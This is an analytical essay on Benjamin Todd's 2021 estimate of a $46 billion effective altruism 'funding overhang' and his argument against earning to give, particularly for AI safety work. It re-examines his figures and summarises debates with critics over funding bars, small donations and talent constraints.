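# The 2021 "funding overhang" and the case against earning to give for AI safety

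## What was the "funding overhang", and how did Todd estimate it?

"Funding overhang" refers to a surplus that members of the effective altruism (EA) movement discussed widely in 2021 and 2022. They believed donors had committed more money to the movement's causes than the available people and projects could use well at the time. Effective altruists try to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways to do the most good with money and careers. Earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income, was once the movement's most distinctive career path. The alternative is direct work, which means tackling a problem oneself, for example as a researcher, grantmaker, manager or founder. The size of the surplus affects which career to choose, because an extra donor adds less relative to an extra researcher when money is plentiful and capable people are scarce.

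The best-known estimate came from Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives advice on careers with a large social impact. In July 2021 he put the money committed to effective altruism at about $46 billion, most of it from two sources. One was Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), a grantmaker that mainly directs the wealth of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz through their foundation, Good Ventures. The other was FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, who had set out to earn to give. In *The growth of effective altruism*, an 80,000 Hours talk from October 2021, Todd recalled that Bankman-Fried had heard the case for earning to give at a student event at MIT in 2012 and then "actually went and did it".

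Open Philanthropy was also the largest funder of 80,000 Hours. 80,000 Hours' *Our donors* lists more than £20 million from it since 2017, out of about £45 million from all donors by January 2026. It also lists much smaller gifts from Bankman-Fried and his trading firm Alameda Research. Todd was therefore estimating the wealth of his own organisation's backers, which gave him a good view of their plans but not an independent one.

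Todd had been making a version of the argument since 2015. In 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), he called a cause talent-constrained if one more paid worker with a particular skill would advance it much more than extra funding equal to that worker's salary. In a funding-constrained cause, extra money buys a lot of progress. Many causes are short of both, so the terms are a matter of degree.

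Todd already considered AI safety research, which aims to prevent advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, more limited by talent than by funding. Elon Musk had recently given $10 million through the Future of Life Institute, and Open Philanthropy had added about $1 million, which it judged enough to cover the remaining high-quality proposals. Todd knew of other wealthy people who wanted to fund safety researchers but thought there were too few good ones. He argued that higher salaries would not help much because the skills took years to learn and few people were interested.

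Todd expected the imbalance to grow over the next two to five years, because Open Philanthropy might eventually give away $8 billion but was granting only tens of millions a year, and many people who were earning to give had barely started their careers. The forecast looked doubtful for a while. No new donor of Good Ventures' size appeared, and between 2017 and 2019 Todd thought the number of people might be catching up with the funding. Then technology shares and cryptocurrencies soared, and so did the value of FTX.

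### The $46 billion

In 80,000 Hours' July 2021 post *Is effective altruism growing?*, Todd added up committed funds, meaning wealth he expected its owners to give to EA causes, even if they had not yet donated any of it. He thought this stock of money was a better measure of the movement's growth than the flow of annual donations, because it determines how much donors can spend in the long run.

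| Donors | $ billion | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy | 22.5 | 90% of Moskovitz's net worth, which Forbes put at $25 billion |
| FTX team | 16.5 | Bankman-Fried's net worth of about $16.2 billion, after a funding round valued FTX at $18 billion; other founders also intended to give |
| Donors through the charity evaluator GiveWell, except Good Ventures | 3.3 | $100 million a year, at a 4% discount rate |
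| Other cryptocurrency donors | 2.0 | A guess |
| Founders Pledge (entrepreneurs) | 0.8 | 25% of $3.1 billion pledged |
| Giving What We Can (pledges from income) | 0.5 | $2.3 billion pledged, assuming that 80% drop out |
| Other medium-sized donors | 0.5 | A guess |
| Total | 46.1 | "Could easily be off by $10 billion" |

The entries sum to $46.1 billion, of which Good Ventures and FTX supply $39 billion, or 85%. The $3.3 billion entry does not match its stated basis, since a permanent income of $100 million a year is worth $2.5 billion at a 4% discount rate. The rate would have to be 3%. This discrepancy is small compared with the error Todd allowed for. He also treated promises unevenly, which matters more. He cut the Giving What We Can pledges by 80%, but took only 10% off Moskovitz's fortune and made no visible deduction from Bankman-Fried's, although Bankman-Fried had said only that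 he intended to donate most of it. A year later, Roman Ugarte's *Dissecting EA's Balance Sheet* put newer valuations into the same table and got $43 billion, with the same two fortunes making up about 80%.

Todd guessed that the stock of funding in 2015 was about $10 billion. This implied 4.6-fold growth, which he reported as 37% a year over five years. The compound rate is closer to 36%, or 29% over the six years from 2015 to mid-2021. FTX, which did not exist in 2015, accounts for nearly half of the increase.

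Todd estimated that donors were giving away only $420 million of this wealth a year, with about 60% coming through Open Philanthropy, 20% from other GiveWell donors and 20% from everyone else. He described this as just over 1% of committed capital, but $420 million is 0.9% of $46 billion. The two figures also come from different years, because Todd had estimated the giving in early 2020, before much of the rise in wealth, using Open Philanthropy's average grants for 2017–2019.

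Giving had grown by about 21% a year since 2015, much more slowly than the stock of committed funds. Part of the lag was deliberate. Open Philanthropy had raised its grants from around $30 million a year in 2014–2015 to between $200 million and $300 million by 2017, then held them level while it evaluated its progress and built up its staff. FTX's founders, whose wealth was hard to turn into cash, were giving only millions. At a 2020 forum of EA leaders, the median view was that donors should give 3% of their capital a year, or about $1.4 billion on $46 billion.

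### Counting the people

Effective altruism has no membership list, so Todd relied on an annual survey in which respondents rate their own engagement from 1 to 5. The bar for level 3 is relatively low. It covers people who have read or listened to a fair amount about EA and sometimes consider its principles when choosing a job or a charity. Levels 4 and 5 cover people who are much more involved, including the staff of EA organisations.

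Many members never fill in the survey, so estimating the total requires an estimate of the response rate. In the October talk, 80,000 Hours described a simple way to get one, which is to find the share of a group of known size, such as the staff of the Centre for Effective Altruism, who completed the survey, and apply that rate to similarly engaged people. In 2019 the rate was about 40%. That year 926 respondents put themselves at level 4 or 5, and dividing by 0.4 gives an estimate of 2,315 members at those levels. Level 3 is harder to estimate because less engaged people are less likely to come across the survey. Including level 3, the research group Rethink Priorities estimated that there were about 6,500 active members, with a 90% confidence interval from 4,700 to 10,000.

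Todd then added 14% for growth during 2020, which gave him 7,400 active members, about 2,600 of them at level 4 or 5. The 14% is shaky because about as many people reported high engagement in the 2020 survey as in the one before, and the estimate rose because the response rate appeared to have fallen. Todd thought there was a reasonable chance that the number of people had not grown at all that year. He also admitted in the comments under *Is effective altruism growing?* that he had mistakenly taken the figure of roughly 7,000 to cover only levels 4 and 5, when it included level 3 as well.

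### From a stock of wealth to a yearly surplus

Todd used what he called "semi-made-up numbers" to show how money and people combine into a surplus. He supposed that EA donors would employ 30% of the community at an average cost of $100,000 a year. He also supposed that they could withdraw 2% of their capital every year for ever without shrinking it in real terms. The yearly surplus is then:

(2% × capital) − (30% × number of people × $100,000)

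For 2015, Todd used $10 billion in capital and 2,500 people. The capital yields $200 million a year and the 750 employees cost $75 million, which leaves a surplus of $125 million. For 2021, he rounded the capital up to $50 billion and used 7,500 people. The capital yields $1 billion a year and the 2,250 employees cost $225 million, which leaves a surplus of $775 million.

Changing the assumptions one or two at a time moves the answer a good deal:

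| Assumptions | Surplus in 2015 ($ million) | Surplus in 2021 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Todd's own | 125 | 775 |
| Yield of 1% | 25 | 275 |
| Yield of 4% | 325 | 1,775 |
| Donors employ 60% of people, or pay $200,000 each | 50 | 550 |
| Donors employ 60% of people and pay $200,000 each | −100 | 100 |
| FTX's $16.5 billion loses 80% of its value | – | 511 |

Todd supported the 2% with studies of past market returns and the dividend yield of global shares. He thought it might be very conservative, since EA donors had earned higher returns than an ordinary portfolio of mostly shares and might do so again. He also noted that donors who planned to spend everything within 30 years could withdraw 3–4%. He offered no evidence for the 30% or the $100,000. Different assumptions would change the size of the 2021 surplus, but in this calculation it disappears only if the yield drops below 0.45% or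 the average employee costs more than about $444,000.

But the arithmetic compares donors' potential income with only one expense, the payroll of their own community. Donors also buy malaria nets and fund university research, and cash transfers to very poor people could absorb billions, so the $775 million is not a measure of money without a good use. Todd accepted that donors could invest spare money or use it to employ people outside the community. He thought the harm of the overhang was in missing opportunities that people who deeply share the EA outlook are best placed to take.

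This kind of surplus can also grow when money and people grow at the same rate. In Todd's example, the community triples. If its capital had also tripled, to $30 billion, there would still have been $4 million per person, as in 2015, but the surplus would have tripled to $375 million. Todd's donor table totals roughly $30 billion without FTX. So on his own numbers, the claim that money had grown proportionally faster than people depended on FTX, which collapsed sixteen months later. This fits Todd's explanation that money and people had seemed to grow at similar rates in 2020, and that the latest FTX deal had changed his mind.

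Todd's second approach was to put a dollar value on the labour. If a year of a member's work is worth between $50,000 and $500,000, and the average member has 20 years of work left, each member's remaining work is worth $1 million to $10 million. For 7,400 people, the total is $7.4 billion to $74 billion. His central guess of around $20 billion is well below the committed capital, but the top of the range is well above it, so this method cannot establish that money was more abundant than labour.

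Todd wrote that he had estimated all of these figures mainly off the top of his head, and that readers should treat the post "more like notes from a podcast than a carefully researched article". On the Effective Altruism Forum, where 80,000 Hours cross-posted it, he added that he had not checked the numbers with the donors, who might not endorse them. He warned that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value in a market crash or to a competitor, and that its founders could not sell a large part of their shares without driving down the price. He thought a crash in technology shares and cryptocurrencies was fairly likely in the short term.

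He still expected the surplus to last at least five years, and thought it could easily take twenty for growth in membership to shrink it, partly because he thought it more likely than not that another donor with around $20 billion would join in the coming years. He also cited the forecasting site Metaculus, where users gave a 50% chance of another donor on Good Ventures' scale within five years. A commenter pointed out that Bankman-Fried's own giving might count towards that forecast, in which case Todd was counting FTX twice, and Todd agreed. By July 2022 he had dropped the word "overhang", and he explained why in *Let's stop saying funding overhang*.

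### Money and people in AI safety

The $46 billion covered every cause, but Todd did not think the surplus was spread evenly. He saw it in "meta" work, which builds the movement itself, and in longtermist causes, which people choose for their effect on the long-run future. The main longtermist causes are AI safety and preventing engineered pandemics. He thought a surplus was less obvious in global health. AI safety should therefore have been among the fields with the most money relative to people.

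In August 2021 he published a breakdown by cause, 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?*, with figures for 2019. The money came mostly from Open Philanthropy's grants database, averaged over three years, plus GiveWell's figures and a guess of $30 million a year for other longtermist and meta donors. For the people, Todd took the most engaged survey respondents, of whom 18% worked on AI, and scaled their answers up to the whole engaged community. He valued a year of anyone's labour at $100,000. The largest entries were these:

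| Cause | Money given in 2019 ($ million) | Engaged people | Value of their labour ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global health and poverty | 185 | 133 | 13 |
| Farm animal welfare | 55 | 221 | 22 |
| Biosecurity | 41 | 96 | 10 |
| AI | 40 | 430 | 43 |
| Meta, including rationality and research on priorities | 26 | 885 | 88 |
| All causes, including smaller ones | 416 | 2,357 | 236 |

Todd described global health, animal welfare and biosecurity as heavy on funding, meta as somewhat heavy on people, and AI as "balanced".

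In October 2021 Todd added a correction: the roughly 2,300 people he had described as level 5 were everyone at level 4 or 5. His calculations still hold if the column is relabelled, because people at level 4 were spread across the causes in much the same way as those at level 5. But only about half of the group had chosen level 5. Counting only them would have given about 200 people in AI, with labour worth $20 million against $40 million in grants. On that count, AI also looks heavy on funding relative to labour.

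The price of labour makes an even bigger difference, and Todd said his $100,000 could be wrong by a factor of ten. When 80,000 Hours posted the breakdown on the Forum, one reader proposed something closer to $400,000, arguing that talent was the scarce resource. At that price the 430 people in AI contribute $172 million a year, more than four times the grants, and the field appears to have plenty of people. Todd agreed that the figure was very uncertain. The reader's reasoning reveals a circularity in the method, because the scarcer good people are, the more each one is worth, and the more labour the cause appears to have in a table like this. The fact that $40 million and $43 million are nearly equal is therefore weak evidence about whether AI safety would have gained more from another dollar or another researcher.

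It is also hard to reconcile with the July post, because Todd compared people with what donors could afford to spend in July, and with what donors had spent in August. Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy expected about half its money to go to longtermist causes and half to global health and wellbeing, according to a reply under *Is effective altruism growing?*. As a rough calculation, half of Good Ventures' $22.5 billion, plus all of FTX's $16.5 billion on the most generous assumption, comes to nearly $28 billion, and 2% of that is about $555 million a year. In 2019 donors gave longtermist and meta causes about $120 million. About 1,650 engaged people worked on those causes, and at Todd's price their labour was worth $165 million, which is less than a third of what donors could afford to spend but more than they had spent.

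The two results are compatible. A research group looking for a grant in 2019 depended on that year's $120 million, however rich the donors were. Someone choosing a career in 2021 had reason to care about the stock of wealth, because donors might spend much more over the decades a career lasts. To do so, they would have to keep their wealth, decide to give it away faster, and find people to judge where it should go. In July 2021 the founders of FTX had not yet set up a foundation.

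## Why did more money weaken the case for earning to give?

Todd made his career argument for longtermist and meta causes in the same July 2021 80,000 Hours post as the $46 billion estimate, and called it a set of "very rough thoughts". It has three premises:

1. Each extra dollar does less good than the one before, because donors pay for the best projects first.
2. Spending money well takes people who can think of large projects, people who can run them and hire staff, and grantmakers who can judge which ones deserve support.
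3. People with these skills were scarce, and donors could not simply hire more of them.

If all three hold, one more suitable person adds more than one more typical donor.

The standard mathematical form of the first premise is logarithmic returns, where each doubling of resources brings the same benefit. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that returns across a whole field roughly follow this pattern. Open Philanthropy assumes this by default, according to the Forum post *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*.

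Diminishing returns apply to people as well as money, so what matters for a career is the ratio between them. Suppose that impact equals *a* × log(money) + *b* × log(people), where *a* and *b* are fixed weights. The sum of money that does as much good as one more person is then:

(*b* ÷ *a*) × (money ÷ people)

In Todd's illustrative figures, money per person rose from $4 million in 2015 to about $6.7 million in 2021. On this simple model, an extra person was worth two-thirds more in donations than in 2015. The shift was moderate, and the boom strengthened a view Todd already held.

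The third premise connects the argument to AI safety. In his October 2021 talk for 80,000 Hours, Todd pointed out that a global health charity can hire capable people who have no interest in effective altruism, so it can spend a lot of money quickly. Organizations working on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, had no existing field to recruit from. They needed people who were "really into the ideas themselves", and Todd thought that engaged members of the movement should work where outsiders were hardest to hire.

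80,000 Hours' 2018 *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'* is more specific about who was missing. Its list includes machine learning researchers who understood the alignment problem, people who could run small nonprofits, researchers who could organize a field without settled questions, and policy experts with the standing to get influential government jobs.

Higher pay was only a partial solution. In an example from the same article, an organisation with ten equally paid staff offers 10% more pay to attract one more person. If it gives the existing staff the same raise out of fairness, their raises add up to one full salary, so the new employee effectively costs about twice the old rate. Many candidates also care about things other than pay.

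### What is a person worth in donations?

Todd put numbers on the comparison. He imagined choosing between finding one more well-suited leader, researcher or grantmaker and finding one more donor. To be as valuable as the person, he thought, the donor would typically have to give over $3 million a year, and often over $10 million. For supporting roles, such as research assistants, operations staff and machine learning engineers, his range was $400,000 to $4 million a year. (Townsend (2022), in *The value of small donations from a longtermist perspective*, mistakenly gave this lower range as Todd's figure for leaders.)

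At these rates, trying for a role looks attractive even when success is unlikely. Todd calculated that a 10% chance of succeeding in a leadership role was worth $300,000 to $2 million a year in expectation, which implies that success is worth $3 million to $20 million a year. At the low end of that range, someone who could otherwise donate $60,000 a year would need only a 2% chance of success to break even. For a supporting role worth $400,000 a year, they would need a 15% chance. These break-even figures don't account for the years spent trying or the value of whatever the person does after failing.

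Todd based the rates on his personal judgement, not on measurement. Others held similar views. 80,000 Hours surveyed leaders of EA organisations in 2017 and 2018, and its *Many EA orgs say they place a lot of financial value* (2018) reports that the median leader would have given up several hundred thousand dollars in donations to keep a recent junior hire, and millions to keep a senior one. But 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* reports that most respondents had thought about the question for only a couple of minutes, and advises readers not to rely on the figures when choosing a career.

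One problem is that organisations were asked how much money they themselves would need as compensation. A group that can already raise all it wants has little use for another million, so it will name a huge sum even if its staff are only moderately productive. The money might do much more good elsewhere. Another problem is that part of the stated value is the cost of finding and training a replacement for the lost employee.

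Todd's version of the comparison avoids some of this, but it leaves out displacement. He asked how much he would pay for an additional person to exist, whereas someone who takes a job usually displaces another applicant. Their contribution is the difference between what the two would achieve in the job, plus whatever good the displaced applicant goes on to do.

Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* gives an idea of how much this matters. It asked 25 people at a meeting of EA leaders how much money would make up for leaving a post unfilled, and how much would make up for hiring their second choice:

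| Average compensation required | Junior post ($) | Senior post ($) |
|---|---|---|
| For leaving the post unfilled | 272,222 | 1,450,000 |
| For hiring the second choice instead of the first | 88,737 | 455,278 |

According to these answers, the person who gets the job adds about a third of what the job is worth. The figure for the senior job is also a single payment, whereas Todd's leader was worth at least $3 million a year. The numbers are also weak, because the answers to each question typically differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000 and some respondents found the questions too hard.

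A survey closer to AI safety produced a much lower rate. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* reports how a blogger's readers with experience in AI alignment compared various goods with one extra technical researcher graduating from a training programme such as MATS. In the median of the 50 usable responses, one such researcher was worth as much as $125,000 in the hands of a good grantmaker. This does not contradict Todd's top figures, since a new graduate is not yet a proven employee or research leader, but it does suggest that valuations in the millions apply to few people.

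### Why the jobs were still hard to get

Todd also counted about 40 supporting jobs in the top problem areas that had appeared on the 80,000 Hours job board in two months, which suggests 240 a year. He guessed that about 1,000 of the movement's 7,400 active members were early in their careers and looking for this kind of work. Even if no outsiders applied and no new members joined, it would take more than four years to place them all.

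This seems odd in a field that is supposed to be short of talent. Part of the explanation is that the field was short of leaders, and each leader creates jobs for at least several people in junior or supporting roles. A field with too few leaders will therefore have too few openings for everyone else. The same few leaders also have to mentor the junior staff.

The cost of management makes employers even more selective. In an illustration from 80,000 Hours, three candidates would produce work worth $150,000, $110,000 and $100,000 a year, and each would take up $100,000 of a manager's time. Their net contributions are $50,000, $10,000 and nothing. The best candidate produces only 36% more than the runner-up but is worth five times as much to the organisation, and the third is not worth hiring. An employer in this position can be desperate for another person like the first and still turn away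 capable applicants.

Rare skills have a similar effect. As 80,000 Hours noted, a typical hiring process accepts between 1% and 10% of applicants, so an employer three times as eager to hire as average would still reject at least 70%. The pattern has persisted in AI safety, where some jobs attract hundreds of applicants but few suitable ones, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*. Grantmakers are even scarcer, with a few dozen worldwide according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*.

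When 80,000 Hours called an organisation talent-constrained in 2018, it sometimes meant only that *someone who could take an important job there* would typically contribute more by taking it than by earning to give. For everyone else, the advice was to test their chances of getting such a job without committing much, and to keep a backup plan.

### What Todd did not claim

Todd still thought earning to give could do a lot of good. In the October talk he guessed that earning to give and donating to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to very poor people, might do more good than 98% of the jobs people take, though he thought the best direct work could do even better. Townsend, who worked for the pledge organisation Giving What We Can, similarly argued that a donation can do a great deal of good even if some other use of the donor's career would do more.

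In the July post, Todd advised people early in their careers to consider other options first, and those already earning to give to consider switching. But he expected earning to give to remain the best choice for some people:

- those with personal constraints on what work they can do
- those who cannot find another role that suits them
- those with unusually high earnings
- those learning a lot in their job, who might switch later

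Todd was also less keen for people to leave earning to give if they had a chance of extreme success, such as selling a start-up. The obvious example was Bankman-Fried's fortune, as it then appeared. Todd called it "arguably a huge vindication" of earning to give, though he thought that so much new money made the next donor less valuable. Together, these views imply that the case against earning to give was weakest for the people most likely to become very rich.

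Donors could also avoid the surplus by supporting causes with less money, such as global health, or by investing and giving later, when money might be scarcer. Many important jobs in government, universities and companies needed no EA funding, so the surplus hardly affected their value.

### How much good does an extra dollar do?

In November 2021, Todd's *Despite billions of extra funding* responded to readers who had concluded from the $46 billion that small donations no longer mattered. Todd argued that donors should ignore the total and look at the funding bar, the lowest cost-effectiveness at which donors will still support a project. In global health, Open Philanthropy expected the bar to fall from about ten times the cost-effectiveness of GiveDirectly to about seven, a drop of only 30%. Todd had no comparable figure for longtermist causes, but his impression was that the bar had fallen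 a little, since funders had begun paying for things like PhD programmes.

Todd then argued that a small donor can do roughly as much good per dollar as a large one. Open Philanthropy had recently given $11 million to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. If someone else gives CHAI $1,000, its budget may grow by $1,000, in which case the gift does about as much good as the last $1,000 from Open Philanthropy. Or Open Philanthropy may give CHAI $1,000 less next time and spend that money on another longtermist project, which is called funging. Todd thought the result would be about as good either way.

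Small donors could sometimes do better than that. Many political campaigns cannot accept more than $5,000 from one person. A donor may know a talented friend who needs money to change careers, or find a project too small to be worth a large foundation's time. Groups that depend on a single foundation also benefit from having other supporters.

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum soon posted a "red-team" reply, a deliberate attempt to find weak points in Todd's case. The critic presumed that large donors had already funded the best projects. On this view, if Open Philanthropy had passed over a project, that was a reason to doubt it, and if Open Philanthropy supported the project, it probably didn't need another donor's money.

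The critic also rejected the funging argument, which says that when a small donor funds a project, Open Philanthropy can spend the money it saves on the next-best project. This works if Open Philanthropy has a fixed budget and spends all of it. But EA donors were giving away only about 1% of their capital a year, which suggested to the critic that they were limited by the time needed to evaluate projects. In that case, if a small donor saves Open Philanthropy $1,000, that money goes unspent, along with billions of other dollars.

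The critic wanted people to start ambitious new projects, and to give to individuals and unusual ideas that foundations would avoid. This was not a defence of earning to give. If freed money does sit idle, Todd's case for direct work becomes stronger.

### Todd's model of diminishing returns

Todd replied with a model in which donors have $10 billion for longtermist work and fund the best opportunities first. Returns fall in steps:

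| Money | Value per dollar | Total value (billion units) |
|---|---|---|
| First $1 billion | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Next $10 billion | 100 | 1,000 |
| Next $100 billion | 10 | 1,000 |
| Next $1,000 billion | 2 | 2,000 |

With $10 billion, donors can pay for everything in the top row and $9 billion of the next. Their average return is:

(1 × 1,000 + 9 × 100) ÷ 10 = 190 units per dollar

If small donors arrive with another $1 million, it earns 100 units per dollar. This is below the average but equal to what the large donors get from their own last dollar. If a new billionaire brings a second $10 billion, $1 billion of it earns 100 and the other $9 billion earns 10:

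(1 × 100 + 9 × 10) ÷ 10 = 19 units per dollar

The second fortune does a tenth as much good as the first, but Todd considered it still well worth giving.

The model supports both parts of Todd's position. Small donations keep their value as long as the total barely changes, while a new fortune on the scale of FTX lowers the value of everyone's next dollar. However, the size of the drop depends on the table's steps. In the table, doubling the money cuts the value of the last dollar from 100 units to 10. Todd said the real curve would be smooth, and on the logarithmic curve that the first three rows approximate, doubling the money only halves the value of the last dollar.

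Todd also used the model to explain why money freed up by small donors need not be wasted. Suppose a large donor plans to give $10 billion evenly over ten years, and small donors contribute $1 billion in the first year. The large donor can cut that year's giving to $100 million and then give $1.1 billion in each of the other nine. Total spending is then $1.1 billion every year, so the small donors' money has paid for an extra $100 million a year. The money that the critic says would sit idle is only spent later, provided the large donor does spend it all.

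Delay may be harmful in AI safety, though. Another commenter objected that if researchers built human-level AI within a few decades, donors would have limited time to influence how it went, and that alignment research was unlikely to become ten times easier within a few years. Even if donors eventually spend all the money they free up in 2021, it would achieve little if they spend it after the critical decisions.

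### What if the good hires run out?

The model also assumes that returns decline gradually. A commenter under Todd's small-donor post doubted this for fields such as AI safety, where most of the money goes on salaries. If a research group has already hired everyone it thinks worth hiring, given how many people its managers can supervise, more money might buy almost nothing until the group finds another good candidate or manager. The same could be true of the whole field if donors already supported every researcher likely to do more good than harm.

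Todd answered that an organisation can nearly always find some use for 1% more money. He argued that even if one organisation hit a sharp limit, returns would still decline smoothly across a community giving about $400 million a year. The commenter accepted this for global health but not for the other main causes.

Todd's averaging argument works if different groups reach their limits at different times. If most AI safety groups lack the same thing, such as experienced research managers, they will reach their limits together, and averaging across them will not smooth the curve of returns. Todd's own argument about careers assumed such a shared shortage. The more literally a donor to AI safety takes that argument, the more they should worry that the next dollar will achieve very little.

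Todd accepted that if money became abundant enough relative to labour, more of it would do little good, but he believed donors could still spend billions more at reasonable cost-effectiveness without any additional people. His example in the small-donor post was CEPI, a $3.5 billion programme to develop vaccines against future pandemics, which he thought could absorb another $1 billion. He estimated that such opportunities were 10 to 100 times less effective than the best longtermist projects. They set a minimum value for longtermist donations in general, but they do not show that alignment research could use the money.

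Over several years, funders can also pay to train the people the field lacks. A commenter on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* estimated that adding one person to a MATS cohort costs between a fifth and a quarter of the roughly $100,000 that respondents thought a researcher was worth. Another commenter replied that the marginal graduate is weaker than the typical one, and that most participants have already spent dozens or hundreds of hours learning about the field, often with help that someone else paid for. An extra researcher therefore costs more than the first estimate, and a new graduate still needs an experienced supervisor.

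## Was the surplus real for everyone, and was it spent carefully?

People objected to talk of surplus money for two opposite reasons. Some said that many projects were still short of money and that the talk was putting donors off. Others thought money had become so easy to get that people were spending it carelessly.

### Projects that were still short of money

The head of one small organisation wrote in a comment under *Despite billions of extra funding* that fundraising had become harder because prospective donors had heard that EA "has loads of money" and assumed that nobody in the movement needed theirs. Organisations that already had all they needed from Open Philanthropy lost nothing. This is one person's account, without figures for the lost donations, but at least one small donor had a similar impression. In *If EA is no longer funding constrained, why should I give?* (2022), a college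 student who had given about $1,000 to GiveWell that year asked why they should give another $1,000 when professional grantmakers seemed to have more than they could spend.

Joey Savoie of Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start new charities, argued in *We need more nuance regarding funding gaps* (2022) that the supply of money depended on a project's cause, its size and how many independent funders were interested. GiveWell, for example, typically looked for organisations that could absorb $10 million or more a year, because evaluating ten that could each use $1 million would take ten times as much work. This made sense for GiveWell but left small global health charities in a difficult position. Other donors might assume that GiveWell had found them ineffective when they were only too small. Animal welfare had much less money, yet a new charity there could grow more easily, because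 smaller funders would support it until Open Philanthropy was ready to consider it.

Savoie's ratings of each cause were rough judgements, which he checked with just over half a dozen funders and charity leaders. A commenter on *We need more nuance regarding funding gaps* objected that large funders would notice and fill gaps this easy to describe. The commenter later added that this was no longer true and that gaps had become "much stickier".

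Luke Freeman, who led Giving What We Can, made a similar complaint in September 2022 in *We're still (extremely) funding constrained*, a poem with a postscript. He accepted that available funding had grown about tenfold in a decade. But GiveWell could not fully fund its top charities, and the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets, still needed more money. He also worried that people who believed there was plenty of money might conclude that an unfunded project was worthless, when it might have fallen just below the bar.

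Neither Savoie nor Freeman claimed that AI safety was short of money. Savoie used AI as his example of a cause that might have very few funding gaps, and Freeman noted that a top AI safety lab could probably pay a decent junior researcher more than the market rate. If their complaints are right, Todd's claim holds mainly for the causes where he already thought the surplus was clearest. But Savoie's point about independent funders applies to AI safety too. Two fortunes supplied most of the expected money, so a researcher whose approach did not appeal to those donors' grantmakers had few other places to ask. A donor with different judgement could therefore still help.

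### Overhang or moving bar?

In July 2021, Todd wrote in the 80,000 Hours post that the "funding overhang" looked even larger in absolute terms than in 2015. By the following summer, markets had fallen and people were asking where the overhang had gone. Todd answered in *Let's stop saying funding overhang* that the term wrongly suggested there was a correct amount of money and that anything above it was surplus. He thought more money was always useful.

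He preferred to talk about the funding bar. Ideally, donors would set it by ranking every opportunity they will face over the coming decades and funding the best first until the money runs out. Discovering better projects therefore raises the bar even if the amount of money stays the same. Direct work has a bar too, set by the last job worth doing. If the bar for funding falls while the bar for direct work stays the same, earning to give becomes less attractive relative to direct work.

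Todd gave these figures for the funding bar:

| | Around 2015 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell charities, compared with cash transfers | 10 times | 7 times | 8 times |
| Longtermist causes, in arbitrary units | 10 | 2 | 3 |

Todd wrote that a twofold change would rarely affect a decision, but that a fivefold or tenfold one was much more likely to. By that test, the change in global health hardly mattered, and the career argument depends on the second row, where the bar fell to a fifth of its 2015 level and was still below a third of that level after the partial recovery.

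That row is a guess, and it is hard to reconcile with Todd's impression in November 2021 that the longtermist bar had fallen only "a little bit" in a few years. It does fit the logarithmic model, which implies that if money grew 4.6-fold, as Todd had estimated, the value of the last dollar fell from 10 units to about 2.2. But he may have had that model in mind when he guessed.

A commenter, Matt Boyd, described a case in which "overhang" might still make sense. New Zealand's medicines agency ranks drugs by cost-effectiveness and pays for them in order until its budget runs out. If it had paid for everything worth funding and still had money left, that would be an overhang. Todd replied that there was no natural point at which things stopped being worth funding. Boyd agreed in theory, but said that in practice people have evaluated only a small number of options, and that once donors have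 funded those, they should pay for more evaluations. Boyd's account seems to describe AI safety better, because experienced grantmakers were scarce there. Money could go unspent because nobody had assessed enough projects, even if good ones existed.

Cotton-Barratt wanted to keep the term, and explained why in *What I mean by "funding overhang"* (2022). He compared the flow of people who want to do projects with the flow of money to pay them. In many academic fields there are far more qualified people than positions, so extra money employs more people, while extra applicants mostly displace others. In a funding overhang, a capable newcomer can usually find funding without taking it from anyone else, while most extra money goes into savings or to other causes. If this was true of AI safety, displacement was a smaller problem for people considering direct work than in an ordinary job market,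 because a good applicant who lost a job to them could find support elsewhere. Another commenter pointed out, and Cotton-Barratt agreed, that the overhang helped only people who met employers' and funders' standards.

In the comments under *Let's stop saying funding overhang*, he also separated two values that people tended to confuse:

- the value of spending more money now to get more work done now
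- the value of having more money at all, including money to spend later

For some key longtermist work, he thought the first was low enough to treat as zero, but the second was not. His very rough figure was 100 "nanodooms" averted per $1 million, or a one-in-ten-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. Todd agreed that the term described something real but preferred to call the field "less funding constrained", which sounds more like a matter of degree.

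The two positions are closer than they look. Todd's bar covers decades of spending, so it measures the second value, which is the one that matters to someone planning a career of donations. The first value explains why an extra researcher could be so useful right away.

### Did a simple message mislead people?

Vaidehi Agarwalla, another commenter, thought Todd had left out his own part in making the term popular. In her view, 80,000 Hours had repeatedly published engaging articles for a wide audience, often with advice that suited only a few readers, and later warned that the community had taken the ideas too far. She cited its articles on earning to give, management consulting and talent gaps as earlier examples. She thought 80,000 Hours often failed to acknowledge in the later articles how the earlier ones had contributed to the problem.

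Todd said he had not meant to hide his role and added a link to his 2021 post. He thought he had been explicit about his role in the other three cases, and called earning to give the earliest and most damaging of them. He considered "funding overhang" a different kind of problem because he did not think it had led anyone to take the wrong career. The main claim, that available funding had grown a lot and that this affected priorities, was still true.

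Todd offered no evidence about people's careers. His 2021 post had explicitly encouraged people earning to give to consider switching, so some may have switched because of a surplus that soon shrank. Whether that was a mistake depends on how well their new work suited them. The harm people reported was to fundraising, and Todd's reply did not address it.

### Was money too easy to get?

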